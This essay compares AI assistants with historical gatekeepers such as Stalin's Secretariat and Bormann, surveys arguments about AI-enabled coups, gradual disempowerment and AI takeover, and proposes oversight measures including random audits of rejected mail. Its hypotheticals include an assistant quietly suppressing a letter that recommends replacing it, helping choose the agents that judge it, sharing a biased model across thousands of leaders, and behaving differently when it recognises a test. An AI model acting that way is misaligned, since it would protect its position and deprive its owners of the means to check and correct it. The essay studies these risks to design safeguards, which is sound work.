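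Leaders can misjudge how much harm removing someone would do. Dwarkesh Podcast's reading notes, *On Kotkin's 2 volumes on Stalin*, raise the question of what would have happened if the Politburo had accepted Stalin's resignation when he offered it. The notes compare him with Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads and parks. Moses threatened to resign under one mayor after another until Governor Nelson Rockefeller accepted his resignation, and nothing bad happened. They also cover the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Unlike Moses when Rockefeller accepted his resignation, Altman had supporters who could act without the board's permission.

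An executive who gave up an AI assistant would have to reconnect accounts, rebuild its notes and perhaps hire someone. But a payroll system is also hard to replace, and it doesn't control the company. The difficulty of replacing an assistant gives it power only if it leads the executive to tolerate behaviour she would otherwise stop.

### The case that AI could take such a position

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let people seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom coups have always needed and who can refuse. If AI systems did their work, a small group could make those systems loyal to itself, openly or in secret. A secretly loyal model that helped build later models might pass its loyalty on to them. This would be a kind of appointment power, since the model would be helping to choose its successors.

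In this argument, people hold the power and AI is their instrument. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a similar scenario. Developers can give a model the goals they want, but others find it hard to check what those goals are, so nobody discovers the chief executive's plot in time. The project's team guessed that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator was between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI does not take over by itself. They thought the chance would be higher if they included small groups. The range reflects different people's guesses and is not based on historical frequencies.

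An AI system that helped someone seize power might not stay obedient. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it. A system with its own aims could then easily take power for itself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting it. Citizens have influence because they vote, but also because governments need them as workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI does more of this work, politicians come to rely on it and have less need to consider what people want. Each minister in such a government might be able to switch off her AI assistant, but none would want to be the only one working without one.

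This argument does more to explain why a leader would rely on AI than how an AI system would become a gatekeeper. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI systems under proper control do not form independent power bases as human officials do. That would make AI attractive to a leader who feared his own staff. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios also require governments to keep extending AI's role after its early failures, and voters or courts might stop them.

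The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes closer to comparing AI with past gatekeepers. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, he observes that powerful subordinates overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, who had little to fear from democratic revolutions. He adds that eunuchs and counsellors learned to manipulate rulers in every sultanate and Chinese empire. In his view, a dictator who adopts AI brings in a subordinate more powerful than himself. *The rise of AI agents*, a summary of Harari's book *Nexus*, gives the example of a dictator who only chooses among policies that an AI has suggested, which leaves the AI in control. Philosophy Now's review of the book, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, notes that an AI, unlike a human subordinate, cannot be sent to the gulag.

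Harari's examples are mostly successes. Poskrebyshev and Wei Zhongxian also controlled access to a ruler, but neither kept any power. Harari also thinks an AI would find it very easy to manipulate a paranoid autocrat, but such a ruler may be just as suspicious of the AI. The threat of punishment also matters less than it seems, because an owner can end an AI system's influence by deleting or retraining it, even if this does not frighten the system.

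*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites Stalin, Hitler and Lenin as evidence that one person can gain enough power to have whole industries built. An AI with that much power could order whatever it needed. However, the essay is about persuasion, and its comparison does not consider Stalin's appointments.

### The case against, and the replies

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects AI to change organisations slowly. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, he distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it and from the gradual adoption of those products. He sees a large gap between models and products, and argues that a model's test results do not show whether a product is useful. He and his co-author, Sayash Kapoor, regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think this does not require drastic measures. On this view, an office would have years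 to learn what an AI assistant should and should not do.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a technology that arrives gradually can still be unlike earlier ones, or hard to control. Gradual change may even help a gatekeeper. Stalin's colleagues had years to react, but spent much of that time fighting each other. Another critic, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, understands Narayanan to expect AI to take over most of Tim Cook's decisions at Apple, but is unsure of having understood him correctly. If that reading is right, the disagreement is less about how much AI will decide than about whether people can stay in charge while it does.

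The first practical objection is that an AI assistant is easy to replace. Its owner can cancel it in an afternoon, while Stalin's opponents needed a majority on the Central Committee. But the owner has to suspect something first, and the replacement may run on the same model. Users who like an assistant can also make it harder to remove. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The objections only delayed the model's removal, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again the following February.

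An owner can also log everything an assistant does. Historians cannot tell how often Bormann held back a paper, because most of his office's files are lost. A log could show every letter that an assistant archived, though people might never read it and it might not give the true reason. Most usefully, an investigator could run the same inbox again with one sender's name changed and see whether the result differed, which nobody could do with Bormann. The company would have to keep the old version of the model for this, and the model might behave differently if it recognised the test.

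An AI system cannot own an estate, hold a seat on a committee or go to court to keep its job. Many gatekeepers have influenced decisions without legal rights, and an AI system can too. But an independent base of power requires something like the land and soldiers that the mayors of the palace had. An AI system would have to hold such things through people, or through accounts and computers it had taken without permission.

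Whether an AI could gain power this way also depends on the kind of organisation. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that even an AI that had learned to manipulate the American president might face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one person. A company whose founder controls most of the votes looks more like the dictatorship, though its bankers and customers can still leave.

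### An AI assistant beside a human secretary

| | Human secretary | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Often leaves with the leader, or moves on after a few years | The model changes often, but the contract and files can outlast several leaders |
| Ambition | May want rank, money or safety | Has no career, but may protect its position or serve its supplier |
| Memory | Remembers favours and forgets details | Can keep years of detail, but may lose an instruction |
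| Records | Decides what to write down | Can leave a full log if the owner keeps one |
| Following | Friends, protégés and people who owe favours | Users who like it and staff who maintain it |
| Leaders served | Usually one | Possibly thousands, through the same model |

The assistant's main advantage may be that it can stay after the leader leaves. Haldeman worked for Nixon personally, but a ministry or company usually buys software for the organisation rather than for one person. When a minister leaves, the assistant and its notes can pass to her successor, who knows less about the job and has more reason to rely on them. British private offices already work this way, because the civil servants stay when the minister goes. The notes matter more here than the model, since a new model can inherit them, along with any bias they contain.

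One AI model could control access to thousands of leaders at once, which no historical gatekeeper did. Suppose an AI assistant schedules a minister's ten daily meetings and gives one to the wrong person every ten days. The minister would hardly notice. But if the same model kept the diaries of 10,000 leaders and had the same bias in each, it would give 1,000 meetings a day to the wrong people. Human secretaries make mistakes too, but they don't all favour the same people.

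A bias this widespread would be easier to find, at least for someone who could compare the diaries. A historian who studies one secretary may have a dozen doubtful cases, while the supplier would have 1,000 new ones a day. But leaders would have good reasons not to share their diaries, and the supplier might be the one benefiting from the bias. A single update could also introduce or remove a bias everywhere overnight.

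### Bormann's influence and Stalin's following

An AI assistant with access to everything but no protection against its owner would have power that depended on the owner, as Bormann's depended on Hitler. Like Bormann, it would probably have the most influence on subjects that bored the leader. If it recorded meetings and drafted the follow-up messages, it could also turn the leader's remarks into orders, as Bormann did. People who were not in the room would not know from the messages alone whether the leader had spoken so firmly. They could check a recording, however, which Hitler's ministers could not do with his lunchtime conversation.

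The counterpart to Stalin's provincial secretaries is harder to identify. People who get a job through a ranking system may not know that it helped them, and they have no reason to feel grateful to it. This makes Daniels's circular flow unlikely. Harris's account, in which officials backed Stalin because he served their interests, fits better. Managers who do well under an AI system might likewise defend it. If the system rewarded frequent written reports, and most of the people promoted under it were good at writing them, they would have reason to oppose a new system that judged people differently, whether or not helping them had been the old one's purpose.

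A following could also consist of other AI agents. Suppose an assistant recommends which agents a company should use to check its work, and an executive reads their reports before deciding whether to renew the assistant's contract. The assistant would then be helping to choose its own judges, which is a small version of the circular flow. Even without any loyalty to the assistant, the agents might overlook the same problems it does, particularly if they ran on the same model. Agents in one case also communicated without permission, so an owner cannot assume that separate agents will act independently. The executive can break the circle by choosing at least one of the checking agents herself.

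Stalin learned from the Secretariat what officials wanted. An assistant that reads a whole company's requests could know even more, such as which manager fears a merger and which one wants a bigger budget. JSE Magazine's *Human touch* describes Meta's plan to give every employee an AI assistant, besides the agent that Mark Zuckerberg is developing for himself. If the same system served both the people making requests and the person deciding on them, it could know what each side would accept. Stalin could also build support by giving officials what they wanted. To do the same, an assistant would need enough discretion over meetings, money or jobs to do favours, and would have to remember who returned them.

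### Second channels, published criteria and separate systems

An executive can keep another route open for people whom the assistant turns away. This works best if the other route uses different software and different staff, since two assistants that run on the same model may screen out the same letter. A private telephone number helps less, because only well-connected people have it. Executives could learn more by speaking each week to a few junior employees chosen at random.

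Published criteria help people outside the office notice when something has gone wrong. If a company promises that a person will answer every safety complaint within two days, an employee who has heard nothing by the third day knows that someone has broken the rule, and can say so. Without the promise, she can only guess whether her message was unimportant. Some people will start to call everything a safety complaint, so the company would have to adjust its criteria from time to time.

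It also makes sense to use one AI assistant to sort mail and another to rank job candidates, with no shared notes. Stalin's Secretariat handled both mail and appointments, so it could learn what people wanted and also influence their careers. Separating the two tasks would lose some useful information, since a candidate's old emails may contain a lot about her. The separation matters most for jobs whose holders will supervise the assistants or decide whether to renew them.

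### Checking what the assistant rejected

The most direct safeguard is to read some of the rejected requests. Suppose a leader receives 500 requests a day and her assistant passes on ten. Of the 490 it rejects, five should have reached her. Someone checks 20 of the 490 at random. The chance that none of the five is among them is:

(485/490) × (484/489) × … × (466/471) ≈ 0.81

The checker therefore has about a 19 per cent chance of catching at least one on any given day. Over ten days, the chance of catching none is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the chance of catching at least one is about 88 per cent. The table shows what a larger sample would achieve if each request takes two minutes to read.

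| Requests checked each day | Reading time | Chance of catching one in a day | Chance over ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 19% | 88% |
| 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 42% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 68% | Almost certain |

These figures assume that the checker recognises every wrongly rejected request she sees. She may not, because a useful warning from a stranger may look like any other complaint. If she recognises only half of them, 20 checks a day give her a 10 per cent chance of finding one each day and a 64 per cent chance over ten days. The company could test both the assistant and the checker by sending messages it knows to be important from unfamiliar addresses, though the assistant might recognise them as tests.

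Over ten days, the checker would find about two of the wrongly rejected requests on average, too few to tell ordinary error from a preference for certain people. She would need several months of results, including who sent each request and what it was about.

Random checks are also unlikely to catch a single deliberate omission. If the assistant suppressed just one letter all year, perhaps one recommending that the assistant be replaced, the checker would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it. She would do better to search the rejected mail for every message about the assistant or its supplier and read them all. She would have to run the search on the mail server itself, because an assistant that had hidden the letter might also leave it out of the results.
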